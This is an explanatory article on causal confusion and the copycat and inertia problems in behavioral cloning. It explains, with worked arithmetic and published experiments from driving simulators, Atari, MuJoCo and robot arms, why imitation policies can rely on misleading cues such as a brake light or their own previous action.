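# Causal confusion and the copycat problem in imitation learning

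## What does it mean for an imitator to mistake the cause of an expert's action?

Causal confusion occurs when a program learning to imitate an expert relies on a signal that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. The program learns to predict what the expert does, but makes mistakes when it acts on its own. Researchers have reported this failure in video games, simulated robots, self-driving software and real robot arms.

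Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, which are moment-by-moment recordings of what an expert observed and did. The expert is usually a person but can also be an existing control program. From the demonstrations, a learning algorithm produces a policy, which is a function that maps what an agent (a car, a robot arm, a player in a game) observes to what it does next. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a numerical reward that captures the task, and it needs trial and error that can be costly or unsafe on real hardware, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

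The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. It treats imitation as supervised learning, the kind of training in which a model learns to reproduce the correct answers attached to a set of examples. Here the examples are observations and the answers are the expert's actions. Given $N$ recorded pairs of an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the expert took, training looks for

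$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$, among those the chosen type of model can express, whose actions differ least on average from the expert's actions on the same observations. The loss $\ell$ measures this difference, for instance as the squared gap between two steering angles. Some researchers instead write the objective as a probability and look for the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely.

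Any input that helps predict $a_i$ lowers the sum, whether or not the expert acted because of it.

### Recordings and rollouts

Engineers usually check a cloned policy by keeping some demonstrations out of training and computing the same average loss on them. This held-out error helps detect memorization, since a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly without learning anything that applies to new ones.

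The other kind of check is a rollout, a run in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. In self-driving research, the two checks are called open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive and compares the path the policy proposes with the one the human took. The recording continues the same way whatever the policy proposes, so, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, the test cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the policy can recover from them. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, normally in a simulator, and scores collisions, progress along the route, and broken traffic rules.

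The two tests draw on different situations. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, give this as the first of several reasons why their results disagree: an open-loop score describes the policy in the states that the expert reached, and a closed-loop score describes it in the states that the policy reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had put the same point as a pair of objectives. Write $d_{\pi^*}$ for the distribution of states that the expert $\pi^*$ visits and $d_{\pi}$ for the distribution that the learner visits. Behavioral cloning minimizes the first of these quantities, while good performance depends on the second:

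$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The first is the learner's average loss over the expert's situations, and the second is its average loss over its own. They would be equal if the learner copied the expert perfectly, but it never quite does. If the learner lets a car drift half a metre towards the kerb, the camera produces images that a careful driver seldom recorded. The learner is more likely to err on these unfamiliar images, and the next error takes the car further off course. This difference between the situations of training and those of use is called distribution shift, or covariate shift when only the inputs change. In most supervised learning the shift has an outside cause, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, but in imitation learning the learner's own actions cause it.

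### The light on the dashboard

Distribution shift can cause problems even for a policy that attends to the right inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described a worse problem, using what has become the standard example. Two neural networks of identical design are trained to imitate the same driver. The first sees the windshield and the dashboard, while the second sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver presses the brake. Both networks reach a low training error. On the road, the second drives well and stops for a pedestrian. The first does not, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

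The two cars are a thought experiment. The paper's actual experiments used simulated control tasks and Atari games, with the previous action added to the input. The two-car example is still the easiest way to define four terms.

A *cause* of the expert's action is a feature of the situation that the expert's decision depends on. The pedestrian is a cause because the driver would not brake if the pedestrian were not there.

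A *nuisance correlate* is an input that predicts the action in the recordings but did not cause it. The brake light is an especially troublesome example because braking turns it on, so a cloned policy that brakes in response to the light reverses cause and effect.

A *confounder* influences both an input and the expert's action, making them correlated. Here, the confounder is what was happening a moment earlier. If the driver was braking a tenth of a second ago, that turned on the light, and the driver is probably still braking because the pedestrian is still in the road. De Haan and colleagues treat the whole previous state and action as the confounder. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the term in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, objecting that the recordings already contain the previous state and action. They class the failure as plain covariate shift.

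An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of waiting to see what value it takes. If someone switches on the dashboard light while the road is empty, the driver carries on, and if someone disconnects the bulb and a pedestrian steps out, the driver still brakes. These two trials show that the light does not cause the driver to brake. Hours of ordinary recordings give little evidence about this, because the light and the brake differ only for an instant each time the driver presses or releases the pedal.

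### Causal confusion, copycats and inertia

Causal confusion, which de Haan and colleagues also call causal misidentification, occurs when a cloned policy fails because it relies on nuisance correlates. Such reliance does not always cause failure. A policy that relies on the brake light would do no harm while a human was still driving, because the light would still track the brake. Problems start when the policy's own decisions control the light.

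In one common form of the problem, the imitator mistakes the expert's previous action for the cause of the next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) named this the copycat problem and illustrated it with a car waiting at a red light. If braking is 0 and throttle is 1, the driver's actions are a run of zeros followed, once the light turns green, by a run of ones. A policy that repeats the previous action gets every step right except the first throttle. It does not need the previous action as an input, because it can recover that action from two successive camera frames. If this policy controls the car at the red light, it never switches to the throttle, even after the light turns green.

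The inertia problem is a form of this mistake that affects stopped cars. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The cloned policies received the car's speed along with the camera image, because without it they could not tell whether reaching the desired speed required the accelerator or the brake. But in recorded driving, a stationary car remains stationary in the overwhelming majority of frames. Low speed therefore predicts no acceleration, and the policies stopped too much and had difficulty restarting.

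The inertia problem is a copycat problem, because a speed of zero indicates that the driver was just holding the brake. The copycat problem is in turn one kind of causal confusion, and Wen and colleagues consider it the most frequent kind. The dashboard light is another copycat problem, since it only displays the driver's last action. Causal confusion can also occur without copying a previous action. If a demonstrator happened to reach left whenever a red cup was in the background, a robot arm could learn to use the cup as its cue for reaching left.

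The literature uses these terms more loosely. A year before the copycat problem was named, Codevilla and colleagues classified inertia as a form of causal confusion. *Workspace Models* (2026), a paper on memory for robots, lists the two broader terms side by side: causal confusion, which is predicting actions from incorrect cues, and copycat behavior, which is repeating earlier actions.

### Why held-out recordings do not expose the error

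Suppose, for example, that a recording lasts 100 seconds at ten frames a second, the driver brakes five times for two seconds each, and the dashboard light in each frame shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong in the first frame of each braking, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after it, when the light is still on. It is therefore wrong in 10 of 1,000 frames, for an accuracy of 99%. A second policy uses the view of the road instead of the light, but reacts two frames late at the start and end of each braking. It is wrong in 20 frames, for an accuracy of 98%.

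When the policies drive, the second brakes all five times, each a fifth of a second late. The first starts with the light off, so it does not brake. That keeps the light off, so the policy never brakes. If something did make it brake once, the light would come on and the policy would never stop braking. Spencer and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which a mistaken decision to brake becomes part of the next input and produces the same decision again.

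The held-out test has ranked the two policies in the wrong order, and collecting more held-out recordings would not help. A human is driving in every recording, so the light follows the brake as reliably in the test data as in the training data. Held-out data exposes patterns that occur in the training sample by chance, but this pattern holds wherever the expert is in control.

Real robots show the same gap between held-out error and task success. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, studied four current types of policy, each trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of a single task, picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. Cowling scored them on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 rollouts on the physical arm from an earlier study of the same policies. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110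 rollouts. It was a version of Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from a random guess, and in 96% of its rollouts the arm never left its resting position. That failure cannot occur in a set of demonstrations, because the demonstrator always moved. The closest match is the short pause at the start of each demonstration, where holding still is correct, so a policy that never starts moving gets those moments right. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70.

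The ranking across all the policies deserves some caution, because Cowling scored them over different lengths of predicted movement, and longer predictions accumulate more error. One pair, SmolVLA and π0.5, is directly comparable. Both are vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a pretrained model of images and text. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from SmolVLA failing to start. Once the arm was moving, the two did about equally well, and among those rollouts SmolVLA's held-out error predicted its success closely. Held-out error therefore measures something real about a policy but does not capture particular failures, such as failing to start.

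Cowling likens the frozen arm to the inertia problem, and the effect of cutting the pauses fits that reading. But inertia is probably not the full explanation, because the room was dimmer during the rollouts than during the demonstrations, and in brighter light the same Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2. These results also come from one task on one arm in one laboratory. More generally, a low held-out error followed by a bad rollout is not enough to diagnose causal confusion, because a policy that uses the right inputs can also drift into situations that its demonstrations never covered. Distinguishing the two requires a further test, such as masking the suspect input or setting it by hand.

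The best-known way to deal with distribution shift is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. This cycle then repeats. For the car with the dashboard light, the first round would produce many frames with a pedestrian ahead, the light dark and the label "brake", so the light would no longer be a good predictor of braking. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents built on language models, with a teacher policy supplying the labels. DAgger requires an expert who can answer on demand, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings where the expert is a person.

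## Why can more information make an imitator worse?

In ordinary supervised learning, an extra input should not hurt a learner that has plenty of data, because the learner can give the new input no weight and do as well as before. If $o$ is the original observation, $z$ is the extra input and $a$ is the expert's action, then

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(\pi(o,z),\,a)\big] \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(\pi(o),\,a)\big]$$

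Both sides are averages over $d_{\pi^*}$, the situations that the expert visits. The inequality may not hold in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to, where the policy with more inputs can be far worse.

### The brake light in numbers

Suppose a recording has 100 steps, and the driver brakes for the 20 consecutive steps when a pedestrian is in the road. A dashboard light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. The policy can also detect pedestrians through the camera, but the detection is wrong on a random 5% of steps.

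A policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes two errors, one at the start of braking and one just after the end, while a policy that brakes whenever it detects a pedestrian makes about five. Training minimises average error, so it favours the policy that uses the light.

Giving the policy both inputs does not fix this. The driver is braking on only one of the 80 steps when the light is off. On the other 79, the detector raises about four false alarms. So when the light is off and the detector reports a pedestrian, the driver is braking only about 19% of the time, and the best prediction is "don't brake". The most accurate policy that uses both inputs therefore never brakes for a pedestrian while the light is off. It makes two errors on average, the same as a policy that uses only the light.

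When a rollout starts with the light off, this policy never brakes, so it misses all 20 steps where it should brake. The policy that uses only the detector brakes on about 19 of those steps and brakes unnecessarily about four times elsewhere.

How strongly training favours the light depends on the recording. If the driver brakes on $k$ separate occasions in $T$ steps, copying the light costs $2k$ errors, while a detector with error rate $\varepsilon$ costs about $\varepsilon T$. The light is the better single predictor whenever

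$$\varepsilon > \frac{2k}{T}$$

Here the threshold is 2%. Recording the same drive at ten times the frame rate would lower it to 0.2%, because the light would still be wrong on only two steps, but out of 1,000. By contrast, with a better detector, one that erred on fewer than one step in 80 of the original recording, the most accurate policy with both inputs would brake for a detected pedestrian even with the light off.

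The problem arises partly because average error counts all mistakes equally. When the light-following policy misses the start of braking, it gets one step in 100 wrong, the same error as releasing the pedal a step late. On the road, however, missing the start of braking is far more serious.

### Reliable inputs and easy inputs

Real policies also weigh inputs by how reliable they were in the recordings. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured this in simulated robot arms that learned to move a can or fit a nut onto a rod from 200 human demonstrations per task. Malili added random noise to the recorded position of the object. The policies also received the arm's own position, which hints at where the object is because demonstrators steer towards it. The trained policies responded to the noisy reading with a fraction $\alpha$ of their normal strength:

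$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise and $V$ is the variance of the error the policy makes when it infers the object's position from the arm alone. With 12 mm of noise on the nut task, the diffusion policies kept only 23% of their normal response. Malili measured $V$ at one noise level and used it to predict $\alpha$ in ten new cases, with an average error of 0.025.

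Discounting a noisy reading makes sense while a person moves the arm. In a rollout the policy moves it, so the arm's position reflects the policy's own earlier estimates. If the reading is wrong by a constant amount, the arm heads for the wrong place, and its position then agrees with the wrong reading. All 15 policies that passed Malili's preset checks followed a constant error more closely than $\alpha$ would suggest, and 8 followed it fully. Policies with a lower $\alpha$ also tended to succeed less often. But the amount of noise in training predicted success just as well in the follow-up test, so it is unclear whether reliance on the arm's position caused the failures. Malili considers the effect related to causal confusion but different from it.

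A policy can also come to rely on an input because it is easy to learn from. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared policies that saw only camera images with policies that also received proprioception, meaning readings of the robot's own body (here, the gripper's position, angle and opening). The policies with proprioception performed 15.8% worse. Lu and colleagues attribute this to proprioception reducing the loss faster than vision does during training. When a gripper closes, for example, only a few pixels change in the image, while the number for the gripper's opening changes plainly. As the remaining error shrinks, so does the training signal that reaches the visual part of the network, which leaves that part undertrained.

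To find out when this matters, Lu and colleagues ran a camera-only policy on a simulated assembly task and substituted the other policy's actions for ten steps at a time. The substitution made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it clearly hurt performance when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together, the stages that require visual information.

Removing body readings altogether can help a great deal. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), policies without them succeeded in 85% of real-robot trials that tested new heights, compared with 0% for policies that had them. For new horizontal positions, the figures were 64% and 6%. The policies without body readings depend on two wide-angle wrist cameras that show everything relevant to the task, so the result may not carry over to robots with less camera coverage.

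These robot results have a different cause from the brake-light example. Even a perfectly trained network would rely on the brake light, because the light is the better predictor. In Lu and colleagues' account, a network can come to rely on gripper readings simply because it learns to use them first.

### Adding the previous action on purpose

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of an extra input directly, using tasks where they could add or leave out a single nuisance correlate. They chose the expert's previous action, which predicts the current one in many control problems. The main experiments covered five tasks:

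| Task | What the policy controls | Original input | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | A weak car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley | Position and velocity | 100 to 5,000 |
| Hopper | A simulated one-legged robot | 11 readings of the body's state | 100 to 300,000 |
| Pong | A paddle in an Atari game | Two consecutive frames | 10,000 to 800,000 |
| Enduro | A racing car in an Atari game | Two consecutive frames | 1,000 to 800,000 |
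| UpNDown | A car on hilly roads in an Atari game | Two consecutive frames | 1,000 to 800,000 |

For each task, de Haan and colleagues trained an expert program by reinforcement learning, then cloned it in two versions. The "confounded" version received the previous action as well as the original input. The action appeared as one extra number in MountainCar, three in Hopper, and a small digit in the corner of the screen in the Atari games. The learner was not told which part of the input held the action. The "original" version did not receive the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, its extra entries held random noise instead, so that both versions had the same number of inputs. Both versions used the same network design and trained on the same demonstrations.

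De Haan and colleagues plotted each version's average reward over five runs against the number of training examples. With more examples, the original version approached the expert's reward. The confounded version either needed many more examples to reach the same level or never reached it.

The result was clearest in Pong, where the confounded version had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the original version but earned a lower reward when it played. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out loss would have picked the worse player. De Haan and colleagues had already found the same reversal on a simulated two-legged walker in a 2018 workshop version of the work. There, the confounded policy's reward did not improve between 100 and 300,000 examples.

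Ordinary overfitting, or memorizing the training examples, cannot explain this reversal, because the confounded policies did well on new examples from the same source. According to the 2018 version, the extra input does not simply make training harder, because the gap appears even when both policies reach the same training error.

Measurements from MountainCar help explain why a learner is so prone to rely on the previous action. De Haan and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each input and the expert's action, which is the amount, in bits, that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Position and velocity, the two true causes of the expert's action, scored 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The previous action scored 0.654 bits, close to velocity and well above position.

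### How far the planted input generalizes

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) repeated the Atari test on a larger scale, with 27 games and eight runs for each, and found a weaker effect. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, plain behavioral cloning averaged 73.2% with the previous action shown as a digit on the screen and 82.0% without it. The digit lowered the score in 18 games, raised it in 8 and made no difference in one. In Pong the scores were close, at 3.2 with the digit and 3.7 without. In Enduro and UpNDown, two of the games in which de Haan and colleagues had found harm, the policies did slightly better with the digit.

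The two set-ups differed in ways that could explain this. The later policies received one frame at a time instead of two, and a single frame does not show which way anything is moving. The previous action may have supplied some of this information, which would offset part of the harm. The demonstrations also came from a different expert.

De Haan and colleagues say they planted the nuisance to make evaluation easier. This gives them good control over the comparison, especially in MountainCar and Hopper, where only the content of the added entries differs. Their experiments show that a strong nuisance correlate is enough to spoil a cloned policy, but not how often ordinary inputs contain one that strong. A digit that shows the exact previous action is a cleaner signal than most cameras or sensors would provide, so the size of the drop in reward is a poor guide to what an engineer should expect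 from, say, adding a second camera.

Unmodified inputs can also contain nuisance correlates. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes one in ordinary Pong, where the screen shows the score. Policies trained on the full image played poorly when the researchers masked the score, while policies trained with the score masked played well whether or not it was visible. The score doesn't affect where the paddle should move, but it evidently helped predict the expert's actions.

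### A driver with a record of its own path

The best-known case from driving is in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which has realistic traffic, and collected 2.5 million training frames with the game's own navigation system as the expert. Every 30 seconds they disturbed the expert's driving so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes.

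The policy took as input the view through the windshield and an overhead diagram of nearby cars and pedestrians. It chose among nine actions, each combining left, straight or right with fast, slow or stop. In some versions, the diagram also showed the car's own past positions or a rough road map. The researchers tested each version at eight locations outside the training data, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time at each location. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's navigation system took over, which counted as an intervention.

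| Overhead diagram | Added to it | Held-out "perplexity" | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces direction of travel | Nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Faces direction of travel | Past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Faces direction of travel | Road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 | 4.12 |
| Faces north | Nothing | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
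| Faces north | Past positions | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |
| Faces north | Road map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 1.92 | 3.46 |

Past positions improved prediction but made the driving worse. With the diagram facing the direction of travel, held-out perplexity fell from 0.989 to 0.834, where lower is better. But the distance between interventions fell by almost half, and interventions and collisions per 100 metres roughly doubled. The map made both prediction and driving worse, though it made prediction only slightly worse.

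The perplexity figures need some interpretation. In the usual definition, which *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets* (2016) applied to driving, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log F(s_i,a_i)\Big\}$$

where $F(s_i,a_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the driver's actual action. Since no probability exceeds 1, this quantity can't fall below 1. Wang and colleagues' figures do fall below 1, and they must be the expression inside the braces, which is the average cross-entropy loss. Converted to true perplexities, 0.989 and 0.834 become about 2.69 and 2.30. The policy without past positions was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.69 actions, and the policy with them among 2.30. The ranking stays the same.

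The driving scores varied widely between runs. Collisions per 100 metres, for example, were 6.49 ± 5.72 with past positions and 3.38 ± 2.55 without. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its exact size, because it was the same on every driving measure and in both orientations of the diagram.

De Haan and colleagues reprinted the direction-of-travel comparison as strong evidence that causal confusion occurs in realistic settings. Wang and colleagues had themselves attributed the result to behavioral cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution. The results fit causal confusion well, since a policy can infer the car's recent steering and acceleration from its past positions. But nobody tested what the policy was responding to by altering the recorded path while holding the road scene fixed. It is also unlikely that the cars were simply failing to restart after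 a stop, because standing still should not double the number of collisions.

### When an extra input helps

An extra input helps when it gives the policy information that the expert relied on and the policy could not otherwise observe. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), a robot arm learned to pull objects out of a tightly packed space by imitating a demonstrator who reacted to several kinds of force readings. Policies that lacked any one of these readings ran out of time significantly more often.

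An imitator can also be missing information about the past. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared plain cloning with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. In a task where two arms pass a hammer between them, the recurrent policy succeeded in 71.3% of trials and the plain one in 17.3%. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people do not act only on what is in front of them, and may also respond to their earlier actions and the course of the task so far. A policy without memory cannot reproduce decisions that depend on this history.

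Mandlekar and colleagues also found that changing which other readings the recurrent policy received could cut its success rate drastically. Memory did not always help. In the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, the recurrent policy succeeded less often than the plain one when both received exact object positions (19.3% against 29.3%), but far more often when both used cameras (67.3% against 20.0%).

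Even a relevant input may fail to help if there are too few demonstrations. In *Self-Supervised Anchoring of Fingertip Sensing to Proprioception and Proactive Actions*, Motoda, Murooka and colleagues (2026) gave robot policies fingertip sensors that detect nearby objects and contact, which cameras often cannot see. Simply adding the signals did not reliably improve performance, and some policies did worse than with vision alone. The researchers suggest that the signals are informative only at certain moments, so a policy has little chance to learn how to use them from a small set of demonstrations. This shortage of data calls for a different remedy than a misleading correlation does.

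Many inputs are both useful and misleading, as speed was for the cloned drivers in CARLA. Past camera frames are another example. They show movement that a single frame hides, but *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six earlier papers in which policies with past frames did worse than policies that saw only the current one. Even when past frames help, the policy may still perform below its potential because, as Wen and colleagues observed, it can also infer the expert's previous action from them.

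## Why do imitators copy their own last action?

Past observations show what the expert was doing a moment ago, which is usually what the expert does next. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that the copycat problem arises when an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and a policy can easily recover the past actions from its observation history, meaning the past observations it receives along with the current one.

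The car at the red light meets both conditions. The driver changes pedals only once, and two successive camera frames show whether the car moved between them, which largely reveals which pedal the driver was pressing. A single frame doesn't reveal this unless the policy also receives the car's speed.

The two conditions can be written as one equation. Let $h_t$ be the observation history, $a_t$ the expert's next action and $I$ the mutual information between two quantities. If the previous action $a_{t-1}$ can be computed from the history, then

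$$I(h_t;\,a_t) \;=\; I(a_{t-1};\,a_t) \;+\; I(h_t;\,a_t \mid a_{t-1})$$

The left side is all the information the history contains about the next action. The first term on the right is the part a copycat uses, and the second is what the history adds once the previous action is known, such as the fact that the light has just turned green. When the first term is large and the second is small, a policy can get close to the lowest possible loss just by copying the previous action.

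### Faster control makes copying more accurate

How small the second term gets depends partly on how often the policy acts. If an expert switches between two actions once every $T$ seconds, and the recording holds $f$ decisions per second, a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong on a fraction $1/(fT)$ of the steps. For an expert who switches every ten seconds:

| Decisions per second | Steps between switches | Steps on which copying errs | Most that other information can add |
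|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 50 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.02 bits |

The last column gives the upper limit on the second term, out of a total of 1 bit, for an expert who spends equal time on each action. A policy that responds to the road and errs on 1% of steps makes fewer errors than copying at two decisions per second, the same number at ten, and five times as many at fifty. Yet the copycat's driving is equally bad at all three rates, because the car never leaves the red light.

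Sampling actions from the policy's predicted probabilities would not solve the copycat problem. If a stopped car makes ten decisions per second and has a 1% chance of switching to driving at each one, it will start after ten seconds on average, whether the traffic light is red or green.

The effect is even stronger for actions that vary smoothly, such as a steering angle. At $f$ decisions per second, the change from one step to the next is roughly proportional to $1/f$, so the squared error of copying the last action is roughly proportional to $1/f^2$. Going from 2 to 50 decisions per second cuts that error by a factor of about 625.

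A high sampling rate can also make a network copy even when it is capable of learning the correct answer. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a small model trained to draw a smooth curve through four given points. Like many vision-language-action models, it produced its output as a series of discrete symbols, predicting each from the ones before. The researchers kept the curves the same but increased the sampling rate from 25 to 800 points per curve. The model did well at low rates, but its error rose steeply at higher ones, until it repeated its first value along the whole curve. Pertsch and colleagues explain that the training signal from each symbol depends on how much new information the symbol adds to the previous ones, which is almost none on a finely sampled smooth curve. The model was copying within a single predicted sequence, not from camera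 frames, but the statistical cause is the same.

Human demonstrations seem to meet the first condition especially well. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) describe them as strongly correlated over time, and built scripted demonstrators for simulated robot arms to reproduce this property. The arms took 50 actions per second. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. Policies that predicted 25 actions together and committed to the whole sequence, called an action chunk, did much better. Copying works less well over a chunk. In the example above, repeating the last action across a chunk of 25 would be wrong on about 2.6% of the predicted steps, instead of 0.2%.

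But the single-action policies in that experiment saw only the current state, so the copycat problem doesn't obviously explain their failure. Park and Levine consider two other explanations, that errors accumulate and that demonstrators' actions depend on the past. They still list the harm that observation history can cause as one of the unexplained "mysteries" of behavioral cloning.

### Evidence from six simulated bodies

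Wen and colleagues tested their hypothesis on six control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a simulated body must run, walk or hop, and in the sixth, Reacher, an arm must move to a target. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning with full information. The clones received only joint positions, without velocities, so they needed history. Their input was the current observation and the one before it.

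To look for copying, the researchers trained a separate small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once for the expert's actions and once for the actions the clone took in its own rollouts. A low error means that past actions alone largely determine the next one. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's.

Part of this predictability can arise without copying. A clone trained on squared error learns the average of the expert's actions in each situation, which smooths out random variation and makes the clone more predictable. The researchers therefore also measured a clone that undergoes the same smoothing but sees only the full current state, including velocities, and no history.

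| Task | Unit of error | Expert | Clone with full state, no history | Clone with positions and history | Reward of history clone, as share of expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10⁻² | 6.91 | 3.56 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Hopper | 10⁻³ | 8.60 | 2.55 | 1.07 | 16% |
| Humanoid | 10⁻¹ | 6.93 | 6.32 | 0.18 | 11% |
| Reacher | 10⁻⁵ | 1.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Not comparable (negative rewards) |
| Walker2d | 10⁻² | 2.47 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 24% |
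| HalfCheetah | 10⁻² | 9.81 | 3.32 | 2.97 | 61% |

In Humanoid, smoothing explains very little of the drop in error, because the error falls from 6.93 to only 6.32 without history but to 0.18 with it. In Reacher, smoothing explains most of the drop, since the clone without history is almost as predictable as the one with it. HalfCheetah is closer to Reacher than to Humanoid. So the measurements are good evidence of copying in some tasks and weak evidence in others.

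Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. A curve fitted to only six points accounted for about 74% of the variation. Ant was a clear exception, with a clone about ten times as predictable as the expert that still earned three-quarters of the expert's reward. Reward also depends on the task and the demonstrations, and the researchers did not claim that copying alone determines it.

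Some of the failures were easy to see. One Walker2d clone fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action and stayed extended when it should have bent. Some HalfCheetah clones never moved from their resting position.

On held-out data, clones with history predicted the expert better in every task than clones that saw a single observation, so they were not simply memorizing their training data. The error fell from 0.0410 to 0.0136 in Walker2d and from 0.5710 to 0.5470 in Humanoid.

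In five of these six tasks, however, history raised the clones' average reward, for example from 363 to 592 in Walker2d. Reward fell only in Humanoid, from 587 to 565, which is less than the variation between training runs. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's introduction, which concerns policies that do worse with history than without it. The clones gained useful information from the earlier observation, but copying probably kept them from using it fully. The best evidence for this is that reward rose in all six tasks when Wen and colleagues trained the network to discard excess information about the previous action.

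The control rate may have enlarged the effect. The policies output a new action at every simulation step, whereas the standard versions of these tasks hold each action for several steps. By the arithmetic above, updating the action more often makes consecutive actions more alike.

The same researchers also found environments, including Atari Pong, where cloning from observation histories did not produce the problem. This is consistent with the failure that de Haan and colleagues found in Pong, because they had printed the previous action on the screen, and reading a label is easier than recovering the action from ordinary frames. It is generally unclear why one shortcut is easier for a network to learn than another, or than the intended solution.

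### Steering in circles and standing still

Engineers of self-driving vehicles noticed the problem long before it had a name. In the mid-2000s, *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, described a 50-centimetre truck that learned to steer around obstacles by imitating a person who drove it by remote control. Its network trained on 95,000 pairs of images from two cameras, recorded at 15 frames per second. When driving, it made ten decisions per second, each based only on the current pair of images.

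The researchers left out earlier frames on purpose. They noted that several frames in a row would help detect nearby obstacles, because the view changes as the truck moves. But successive frames also reveal the truck's current rate of turn, which is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle because a person steers smoothly, with long stable periods. They predicted that a network trained on successive frames would keep the truck turning at its current rate, so the truck "would simply turn in circles". This argument already contains both of Wen and colleagues' conditions, but the paper reports no experiment with a truck that received several frames.

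Leaving out the past can make a policy worse, because the previous action is sometimes a legitimate reason for the next one. LeCun and colleagues point out that a driver can often pass an obstacle on either side. A driver who has started to go left should normally keep going left, but a policy that decides again at every frame may waver. Spencer and colleagues likewise consider some dependence on past actions essential for smooth control.

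The inertia problem in CARLA arose even though the policies saw no past frames. Codevilla and colleagues gave their policies one camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The demonstrator, a program with full access to the simulation, drove at about 35 km/h on straight roads and stopped for red lights, pedestrians and cars ahead. The simulator recorded a frame every tenth of a second, so a 30-second wait at a light adds 300 frames at zero speed, and the driver presses the throttle only at the very end. The rule "at zero speed, do not accelerate" matches the driver's action in about 299 of those frames.

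The researchers designed a benchmark called NoCrash to test the policies. It has three tasks of 25 routes each: an empty town, regular traffic and dense traffic. A policy succeeds if it reaches its destination within a time limit without a collision. The researchers tested the policies in the training town and a new one, in familiar and unfamiliar weather. They attributed a failure to the inertia problem when the car stood still and the policy did not try to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds (80 time steps) before time ran out.

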